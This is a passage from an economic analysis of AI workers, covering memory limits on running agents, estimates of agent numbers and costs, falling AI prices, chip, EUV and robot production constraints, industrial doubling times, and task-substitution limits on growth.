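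Suppose each agent's cache takes up 5 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold at most 16 agents, even with the model stored elsewhere. Its memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes a second, enough to read 670 such caches. Each token requires reading one cache, so the chip can't generate more than 670 tokens a second in total. At GPT-5's estimated 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, it would be using only 3% to 20% of its dense 8-bit speed. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory wouldn't raise the 670-token limit.

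Ordinary chat needs much less memory because conversations are short. An agent might call the model dozens of times for one request, and each call has to include everything that came before. According to Quartz (2026), researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and questions about code. On RE-Bench, the agents read 58 tokens for every one they wrote. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen. Keeping the cache reduces the FLOP needed for rereading but ties up memory.

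*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system producing tokens may be using little of its arithmetic capacity and little of its memory's speed because the memory is too full to take on more sessions. This could happen, for example, when agents wait for a program to finish running, since their caches still take up space unless the operator moves them elsewhere and loads them back later.

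The same shortage exists in factories. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips bought more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to the processor, but Epoch AI found that they used only about 12% of advanced chip-making capacity for processors. The three major suppliers of this memory have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027.

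For these reasons, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips by their memory and by how fast they communicate with each other, as well as by FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only FLOP/s understates this growth, so the price of a FLOP is an unreliable guide to how fast AI workers are getting cheaper.

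### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a second estimate, based on memory, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300s that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates the number of agents on the most capable models at 33 million to 171 million. Each could run 168 hours a week, so together they would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The US has about 100 million knowledge workers.

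The choice of model affects the total number of agents more than anything else. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 million to 60 million agents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. The same hardware could therefore run 30 to 60 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Forecasters need to decide how good an AI worker has to be before they can choose a single FLOP/s figure for it.

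A rough brain-based estimate gives a similar answer this time. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have the computing power of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. At 1.26 H100s per brain, that would run 79 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. The match doesn't mean much, because an agent here is one running session of a model, and nobody chose that unit to equal a person. Agents can work much faster than people, so an hour of an agent's work might replace several hours of human work, or none if the result is wrong.

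The estimate also implies a price per agent. If a fifth of the hardware served paying customers at current rates, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If that revenue corresponds to the 30 million to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, an agent costs about $50 an hour, close to the $54 that a US employee costs. The agent would be much cheaper than the employee if it did five hours of human work in each hour. Li and Bye warn that demand may not grow fast enough to employ so many agents, and their revenue figures depend on current prices holding. At the present growth rate of fivefold a year, the leading companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

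### How fast the price is falling

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen in the past. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A year earlier, Gundlach and colleagues had found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

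In one example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. But Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, note that the price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

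If the cost of AI workers fell 13-fold a year, it would fall tenfold every 11 months. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would then matter for less than a year, and the payback period at launch would soon be out of date. The same trend makes 2025 token counts a poor guide to what AI workers will need in 2030.

Whether the trend applies to whole jobs is much less clear. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices to compare several ways of measuring it:

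| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Same model, followed over time | Down about 10% |
| Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale | Down about 52%, or 2.1-fold |
| Per completed task | No longer falling |

The price per task stopped falling because newer models generate so much reasoning before they answer that their token use rose faster than the price per token fell. Roodman looks at the least a buyer could pay for a fixed level of performance, but someone who always wants the best available model doesn't get that saving. For the chip calculation, the 13-fold figure applies if an AI worker only has to be good enough for a given job. It is too high if each worker has to keep up with competitors who use the latest models.

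Benchmarks are also an unreliable way to measure prices. When Zhu removed the ones whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total quality-adjusted decline of only 0.73. The 13-fold figure also comes from benchmarks, so it may be similarly sensitive to which ones are included. As one reader of Roodman and Bye commented, completing real work also takes retries, checks and a person to approve the result, none of which is likely to get 13 times cheaper in a year.

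### Companies that spend more on AI than on staff

Some companies already have AI bills that appear far higher than $1 to $10 for an hour of work. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios in April 2026 that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents this as a sign that AI costs more than human workers. It is weak evidence for that, because Catanzaro runs applied deep learning, and a team that develops AI needs a lot of computing to train and test models, whether or not any AI system is doing an employee's work.

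Uber is a more relevant case because it buys AI tools to write ordinary software. Its technology chief said it had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. But Uber had also encouraged employees to use the tools by setting up leaderboards, which reward spending whether or not it is worthwhile. Rogelberg also cites MIT research from 2024, which found that automation would be cost-effective in only 23% of roles where vision is central to the work.

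The best figure comes from OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, according to *The jagged frontier*. That is three times the cost of a median US software developer, which is about $800 per working day with benefits, and OpenAI also pays the researcher's salary.

The $2,400 figure uses list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. If hardware accounts for 20% to 30% of the list price, the real cost is $480 to $720 a day, slightly less than the developer costs. That would still be enough to rent 7 to 11 H100s around the clock at $2.74 an hour, which would match six to nine brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

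These researchers get many hours of work for the money. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Use measured at list prices was also rising very quickly, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, so the number of agent-workdays was probably a good deal higher by October. At $50 an hour, $2,400 would pay for six agent-workdays.

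Bills can rise while prices fall because use is growing faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. A price falling 13-fold a year would drop only about 4.5-fold in those seven months. A large bill therefore doesn't show that AI is an expensive way to do a given task. Researchers may be giving AI tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as trying twenty versions of an experiment instead of two.

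The bill does show that a lot of AI can work alongside one person without replacing that person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set research priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose whether to deploy a system. If replacing a researcher took as much hardware as the researcher's agents use now, an AI worker would cost six to nine times the brain-based figure, and the five-year doubling time in the growth model would become 17 to 23 years. That isn't a forecast either, because the missing skills might need better software rather than more hardware.

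### Choosing a figure from both kinds of evidence

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. These models could do many of the individual tasks in METR's tests for a few dollars, so a model that does individual tasks cheaply isn't necessarily a cheap employee.

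For a task that AI can already do, measured costs are better evidence than any brain estimate, and they should include failed attempts and checking. For a whole job, 10^15 FLOP/s is still a reasonable central value. The token count suggests that the hardware could cost about a sixth of what that value implies, and OpenAI's spending suggests that it could cost six to nine times as much. This range is narrower than the one from neuroscience, but both ends come from systems that can't yet do a whole job, and the cost of the first system that can may fall outside it.

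## Checking whether chips, factories and robots can double as fast

An AI worker's hardware has to come from a factory, whatever the worker costs. In Binder's example, a robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it runs nonstop. Yet he expects an economy staffed by such robots to take about a year to double its output.

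The six weeks are a financial payback period, which shows how much people would want more robots. The year is a physical doubling time, which is how long all the robots, factories, mines and power stations together would take to duplicate themselves.

The physical doubling time is longer because a product's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gave the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and owned about $100 billion of factories and equipment, whose cost it recovers over many years. To build a second set within one year from its own revenue, it might have had to double its prices.

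Customers could probably afford to pay twice as much for hardware, since an AI worker that repays $46,000 in five months would repay $92,000 in ten. But TSMC would still have to wait for other companies to make the equipment and for builders to put up the factories.

A growing industry also has to pay for buildings and equipment before anyone uses them. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that 100 gigawatts of new AI computing a year would cost about $5 trillion at current prices. If the industry planned to add 150 gigawatts the following year, it would already have to be putting up the buildings for that capacity and ordering turbines for the year after that. He put the total, including this advance spending, at $7 trillion to $10 trillion.

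### Where the growth in AI chips comes from

AI computing capacity roughly triples each year. In his July 2026 post for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel split this growth into three factors, which multiply to about 3:

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Doubling time from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 2.1 years |
| New chip factories | 1.2 | 3.8 years |
| AI chips displacing other products | 1.8 | 14 months |
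| All three | 3.0 | 8 months |
| Better chips and new factories only | 1.7 | 16 months |

The largest factor, which will run out soonest, is AI companies buying wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs. Wafers are the silicon discs on which chip factories print circuits. Patel expects AI's share of the wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the newest AI chips use, to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. After that, taking every remaining wafer would give AI a one-time increase of only 16%. AI chips will later move to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which now makes phone chips, so they can continue to displace some phone chips there.

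Epoch AI found slightly slower growth using sales data. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Dylan Patel's forecasts also show growth slowing. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. If each new gigawatt does 1.4 times as much computing as one added the year before, the computing power added each year would grow 2.3-fold in 2027, then about twofold in both 2028 and 2029, which is still very fast for a manufacturing industry.

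### The machines that print the chips

New factories contribute so little because they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier, and each machine sells for $300 million to $400 million. In March 2026 Dylan Patel worked out for the Dwarkesh Podcast how many AI chips these machines could support:

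1. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of memory.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips a year therefore needs about 3.5 machines.
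4. Chip makers already had 250 to 300 machines. ASML would make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
5. If all 700 worked on AI chips, they could make 200 gigawatts' worth a year.

On these figures, the number of machines grows by 19% a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, which matches Dwarkesh Patel's factor of 1.2. To double the number in a single year, ASML would have to deliver about 345 machines in 2027 instead of 80.

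ASML has since become more ambitious. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Its chief executive now expects supply to fall short of demand in both years and is looking for ways to expand further (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

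| ASML's output after 70 machines in 2026 | Machines at the end of 2030 | AI chips they could make per year | Growth in machines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 gigawatts | 19% |
| 30% more in 2027 and 2028, then constant | 790 | 225 gigawatts | 23% |
| 30% more every year | 910 | 260 gigawatts | 27% |

(The last two rows assume that ASML's plans apply fully to EUV machines and that nobody retires any.)

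Even in the last row, the number of machines takes almost three years to double, because a year's output is small compared with what chip makers already own. The machines are also getting better, which Dylan Patel left out for simplicity. Newer ones process more than twice as many wafers as the first ones, so 200 gigawatts is probably too low a ceiling.

### Why money doesn't fix it quickly

Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a factory able to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year costs about $6 billion. Over the factory's first five years, the first year's chips would run for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years. AI companies would earn $1.5 trillion from these chips at his figure of $100 billion per gigawatt-year, or $750 billion at the $50 billion per gigawatt-year that Dylan Patel gives as Anthropic's best result.

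Most of that money wouldn't go to the factory's owner. Five gigawatts of data centres would cost around $250 billion, and the AI companies also have to pay for research. But the factory is such a small part of the total that its cost could rise several times over and the project would still be profitable. If financial incentives alone determined how fast chip production grew, it would already be growing much faster.

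Dylan Patel blames caution and slow supply chains. Each EUV machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, which he guesses has fewer than a thousand people working on them. ASML has thousands of other suppliers, and each has to expect future demand before it expands. Giving Zeiss $10 billion would help, he said, but every other company in the chain would need similar funding. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre.

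Shulman expects AI workers to remove much of this delay. He says chip companies expand much more slowly than they physically could because they fear being left with idle factories and because training skilled staff takes years. Enormous profits would ease the fear of idle factories, and copies of an expert AI engineer would solve the staffing problem. He also notes that several companies have grown their production of complex technology by 30% to 50% a year for many years.

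Shulman's argument is convincing for a decade as a whole but much less so for the first two or three years, when most chips would come from factories and machines that companies had ordered before the AI workers existed.

In the 2023 growth model, the US alone would spend $4 trillion on AI workers in the first year. At $46,000 each, that would buy 87 million. A gigawatt runs about a million such workers, so the world's new chips would support only 50 million in 2027 and 70 million in 2028, even if they were used for nothing else. Growth would therefore start more slowly in practice than in the model.

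Chip supply wouldn't hold back growth for long if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run one AI worker. The chips made from 2026 to 2029 would run about 245 million AI workers, which, working around the clock, would put in the hours of more than a billion people. If each worker needs 10^16 FLOP/s, the same chips would supply the hours of only about 100 million people, and the chip shortage would last much longer.

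### Electricity and builders

Dylan Patel considers power a smaller obstacle than chips because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, and together they produce about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, but data centres can also use aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He follows 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone, and they have hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres.

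These alternatives can cost more than twice as much per kilowatt, but they add little to the cost of computing. In his example, an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour would cost $1.50 if the price of power doubled. The US grid also has about 200 gigawatts of capacity that sits idle except during a few hours of peak demand. Data centres could use it if batteries or backup generators covered those hours, though he admits that the regulations would be difficult.

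He is more worried about labour. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 people working on it. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts would take over 400,000 people, and the US has about 800,000 electricians. Builders are trying to need fewer workers by having factories assemble whole rows of servers with the wiring and cooling already in place.

Power could still become the main limit later. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double during an industrial boom, and another two to double again. Power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output, and the industry is already large.

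### How fast factories could make more factories

Chips are only one product. To estimate how fast everything else could grow, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into more factories, they would produce their own worth in about two years. (The note prints billions, but the figures are clearly trillions.)

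They then make three adjustments. About half of the value added pays for human labour, and robots would probably cost less. Automated factories could run day and night, which they think would more than offset the robots' cost. They also expect AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a final doubling time of roughly a year or less.

The last adjustment has the least evidence behind it. The calculation also covers only manufacturing, leaving out the equipment used by the industries that supply a new factory with electricity, ore and transport. Davidson and Hadshar seem unsure how much confidence to place in the result. Their two methods each give a year or less, but they end the same appendix by saying they expect "a few years, rather than months or decades".

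Their other method, which starts from the price of a humanoid robot, also gives a doubling time of about a year. They lengthened the original estimate of five months partly because a new factory now takes one to two years to build. A robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories to be built within weeks, about 50 times faster than now.

### Binder's calculation from industry data

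Binder accounts for the supporting industries using input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each one owns. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything. This is the von Neumann growth rate.

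Suppose an economy has two industries, and $1 million of machine shops can make $1 million of equipment a year but needs $500,000 of power stations to run. A working set of both costs $1.5 million, so the shops take a year and a half to reproduce it, rather than the one year you would get by counting only the shops. With continuous reinvestment, the economy grows at a rate of 67% a year and doubles in 12.5 months, instead of the 8 months you would get by ignoring the power stations.

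An economy with hundreds of industries grows fastest when each one is just large enough to supply the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series, also calculates a physical payback time for each industry that counts everything the industry uses indirectly. The economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry allows.

| Binder's assumptions | Doubling time |
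|---|---|
| 2017 US methods, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels | Nearer 2 years |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from a later part of the series, which lets the economy switch to cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and to methods that use more labour. A fast-growing economy has reason to build less durable things, because building a power station to last 40 years wastes effort if the economy will be a hundred times larger in ten. Binder calls this part of the series a "grab bag" of uncertain effects, so the one-year figure is more reliable.

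That figure still depends on how hard factories can run. The first part of the series considers four levels of use, from current operations to a theoretical maximum, and later parts assume factories run as they would in a national emergency. Machines designed for one or two shifts might wear out faster if they ran continuously.

Raw materials could also become more expensive. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth, though cheap oil would run out. One reader of the series calculated that extracting today's amounts of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. The reader accepted that people would use less of both metals as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. Because the 1% figure covers all mining, it may not reveal a shortage of a single metal.

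### The first doubling would be slower

Nearly all of today's factories need people, so an economy that can double every year won't start doing so as soon as the software arrives. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* models this with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share of the existing economy's output each year. Output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. The time this takes is:

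T = ln(1 + g × k / i) / g

Here g is the automated sector's growth rate, i is the share of existing output that goes into it, and k is the value of capital per dollar of yearly output. In the US, k was about 3.5 in 2019.

| Share of existing output invested | First doubling, if the new sector doubles every year | First doubling, if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 years | 9.3 years |
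| 10% | 4.7 years | 7.4 years |
| 20% | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |

Quadrupling the investment shortens the wait by only two to four years, because most of the growth comes from the new sector's own reinvestment.

In the 2023 growth model, by contrast, the first doubling is fast and later ones are slower, because its AI workers can use existing offices, factories and machines. In Binder's model, they have to wait for robots and automated factories. The growth model is more plausible for office work, and Binder's is more plausible for physical production.

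Human workers could close some of the gap. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that, before there are many robots, AI could direct people through phones and sensors. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive, running firms three times as well, and moving office workers into manual jobs. This seems too high. The best firms do better partly because they have better workers and equipment, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the advantage twice. But even a twofold gain would provide the first doubling without any robots.

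### Shulman's faster estimate

Shulman uses the brain's power consumption of 20 watts to estimate how large an AI economy could become, not how fast it could grow. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Capturing 5% to 10% of that would provide around a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 computers as efficient as the brain. Today's H100s and their servers draw about 1,600 watts to match one brain's compute, so the same power would run only about 600 brain equivalents per person.

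World energy use is now around 10^13 watts, so it could grow about a thousandfold, or double ten times, before reaching the lower end of Shulman's range. If the economy doubled every year and its energy use kept pace, that would take ten years. Explosive growth on Earth would therefore have to be fairly brief unless energy efficiency improved a great deal.

Shulman bases his estimate of the speed on several comparisons. An industrial robot that costs $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers if it had good enough software, and would pay for itself in well under a year. The best solar panels produce the energy used to make them in less than a year, or about eight months in a sunny desert. He expects technology to cut this time by a factor of ten or so, which would allow energy production to double in about a month.

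The solar comparison is useful because it measures energy, so wages and market prices don't affect it. But as Shulman says, the usual figure spreads the energy needed to build a panel factory over many years of production. If panel production doubled every year, the factories would account for much more of the energy, and the payback time would be longer.

Shulman also points to living things that multiply quickly. Some bacteria double in 12 hours, duckweed doubles in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, so an industrial economy might need years to double. Shulman replied that food often limits large animals. Farm chickens with unlimited food grow far bigger in six weeks than wild adult chickens.

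These examples show that no law of physics prevents complex machinery from copying itself within weeks. They give little evidence about when engineers could build such machinery, which would also have to make things that fruit flies don't, such as EUV machines. Shulman says that someone who thought manufacturing was already near its limits could argue for a doubling time of one, two or even four years. His estimate of a few months therefore depends on much better technology, which he expects AI researchers to provide.

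### How many robots the world could make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), examines how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number had been doubling every six months, but mostly because researchers and marketing departments were buying them. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, had reached 570,000 a year and was doubling only every eight years.

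The price of humanoid robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Davidson and Hadshar put commercial production costs at $30,000 to $150,000. Humanoids use much the same kinds of parts as cars, so Binder expects their cost to fall to tens of thousands of dollars once companies make them in numbers similar to cars.

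Denain and Rivière checked whether the world makes enough of each part of a humanoid robot. Cameras, batteries and most other components are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These are the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Each humanoid in their design needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. Factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

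That ceiling assumes nobody else gets any reducers. It could also fall if robots had more complex hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say similar designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. But simple grippers may be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing.

This limit can rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a US car plant takes six to ten months.

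If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 million to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

Going from 16,000 robots a year in 2025 to 10 million in 2030 means doubling production about every six and a half months. If those 10 million robots worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 44 million people, or just over 1% of the world's workers. A new industry can double very quickly for years before it makes much difference to world output.

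Wars provide some evidence about how fast production can rise. During the Second World War, US fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year and tank production 4.5-fold, doubling every six to eight months. But the US achieved this partly by converting car factories, which is much faster than doubling the total number of factories. Similarly, AI chip production has grown faster by taking wafers from phones.

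Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build more robots and assume that ordinary people run the expansion, so their figures are most useful for the first few years. Binder, and also Davidson and Hadshar, describe what could happen once there are enough robots for that feedback to matter.

### Why the estimates agree

| | With roughly present technology | With better methods or technology |
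|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | About a year, perhaps a few | Days or weeks, at the physical limit |
| Binder | One to two years | 4 to 8 months |
| Shulman | One to four years, on a sceptic's assumptions | A few months or less |

The results are similar partly because factories produce goods worth as much as their own equipment within a year or two. This is true of US manufacturing as a whole, and TSMC's plant was worth about 17 months of its revenue. Energy measurements of solar panels add some independent support. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, even with human workers.

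But the estimates aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their comparison of factory output with factory value, and both calculations use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If that data undervalues old equipment, for example, both estimates will overstate how fast doubling can happen.

They also share assumptions that industry data can't test. All three assume that AI and robots can take over essentially every job in the production chain, including construction, mining and repairs. They also assume that owners reinvest most of the output, that governments let them build, and that equipment can run almost continuously. If one essential job still needed people, Binder argues, workers from the automated jobs could move into it. If people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That works only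 if the displaced workers can learn the remaining job quickly and are in the right place.

The physical estimates are much less sensitive to the brain figure than the growth model is. Binder finds that making robots and chips ten times more expensive would barely change his doubling time, because they are a small part of what an industrial economy has to build. In the 2023 model, the same change cuts growth by a factor of five, because its formula puts 70% of investment into AI workers however much they cost. Binder instead keeps roughly the amount of labour that US industries used in 2017. His approach is more realistic for a steel mill, where extra workers soon stop being useful, but it is of little use for software or research, where extra AI workers might be useful without many more machines.

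## Testing whether output grows in step with the number of AI workers

The 2023 growth model assumes that doubling workers and capital doubles output, which is reasonable if AI workers can do every job. But if some tasks still need people, an economy can run short of those tasks even when it has plenty of everything else. Patel raised this problem, known as the Baumol effect, with Besiroglu.

If a hospital had unlimited AI for reading scans, writing notes and planning shifts, but no machine that could wash and turn patients, it could treat more people for a while by moving staff from paperwork to nursing. After that, it could grow only as fast as it found more nurses. Nursing would also take up most of its budget, because everything else would be nearly free.

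### A formula for the limit

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could rise before tasks that still need humans stopped it. They treat the economy as a large set of equally important tasks and use f for the share that AI can't do cheaply. They use ρ for how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When ρ is 1, tasks are interchangeable. When ρ is below 0, output needs some of every task, and the more negative ρ is, the more closely output follows the scarcest one.

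Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of the tasks it can do, and everyone who used to do them switches to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of:

f^((1 − ρ) / ρ)

If people still do a tenth of tasks and ρ is −1, the exponent is 2 / −1, or −2. Output then rises by a factor of 0.1^−2, or 100.

When ρ is −1, the economy behaves like a job whose steps follow one another. Say the job has ten steps, each done by a different person in an hour, so it takes ten hours. If AI makes nine steps instant, the job takes one hour, a tenfold gain. If the nine people AI replaced then help with the last step, that step takes six minutes, another tenfold gain.

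In the harshest case that Erdil and Besiroglu tabulate, people do a quarter of tasks and ρ is −2. Output still rises eightfold, but much of the gain comes from people switching to those tasks from other jobs. If nobody could switch, output would only double.

| Share of tasks left to people | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 times | 400 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 3,200 times | 100 times | 32 times |
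| 25% | 128 times | 16 times | 8 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that ρ is below −2. They cite a review of US studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. This elasticity, which measures how easily one input replaces another, equals 1 / (1 − ρ), so the range corresponds to ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. They admit they don't have good information about f.

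### How long the rise takes

The formula gives a one-off rise in output, and the growth rate depends on how many years it takes.

| Total rise | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 58% | 26% | 12% |
| 32 times | 41% | 19% | 9% |
| 8 times | 23% | 11% | 5% |

For growth to average 30% a year, the hundredfold rise would have to happen within about 17 years and the eightfold rise within eight. This explains why Erdil and Besiroglu say in one place that a 25% human share with ρ at −2 could still allow explosive growth, and in another that the same values could plausibly prevent it.

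Growth would speed up over time, because automating a task adds more to output when fewer human tasks remain. Suppose AI takes over 3% of today's tasks each year for 30 years, until a tenth are left to humans, and ρ is −1. Output grows by 7% a year in the first decade, 12% in the second and 32% in the third. An economist looking only at the first decade would see strong but not explosive growth.

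The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour. If a tenth of tasks stay with people and ρ is −1, AI labour equal to nine times the human workforce would raise output tenfold, whereas unlimited AI labour would raise it a hundredfold. Supplying nine times the labour of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take about 7.4 billion AI workers running around the clock. At $46,000 each, they would cost $340 trillion, three times the world's yearly output. Raising output to 92 times today's level would take a hundred times as many AI workers. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million AI workers.

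Phil Trammell, the Stanford economist who surveyed growth models with Korinek, gave Epoch AI another reason for caution. Task models assume AI can take over one task without affecting the others. He described a colleague who wrote him an email and then discussed it with him on a call. AI could have written the email, but she would have had to learn what was in it before the call, so writing it herself was faster. If many jobs are like this, automation will raise output later than task models predict, and then more suddenly.

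### Weak links

Economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect much slower growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. He calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3, which corresponds to ρ of −2.3. That is outside the range Erdil and Besiroglu cite, but the difference makes sense because a study of capital and labour as a whole may overstate how easily tasks substitute for each other. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks, and such a study can pick up both effects.

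Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI did unlimited amounts of all "cognitive" work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. They assume that half of workers' pay, which is about two-thirds of US output, goes to cognitive work. They find that output would rise by only about 18%.

This is close to a direct test of the chip calculation, because the $46,000 AI worker has no robot body and can do only computer work. The 18% figure holds only if nothing else changes, though. If the people AI replaced moved into the remaining human work and doubled the labour available there, the same equation would give a rise of about 48%.

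| Elasticity | ρ | Output if replaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
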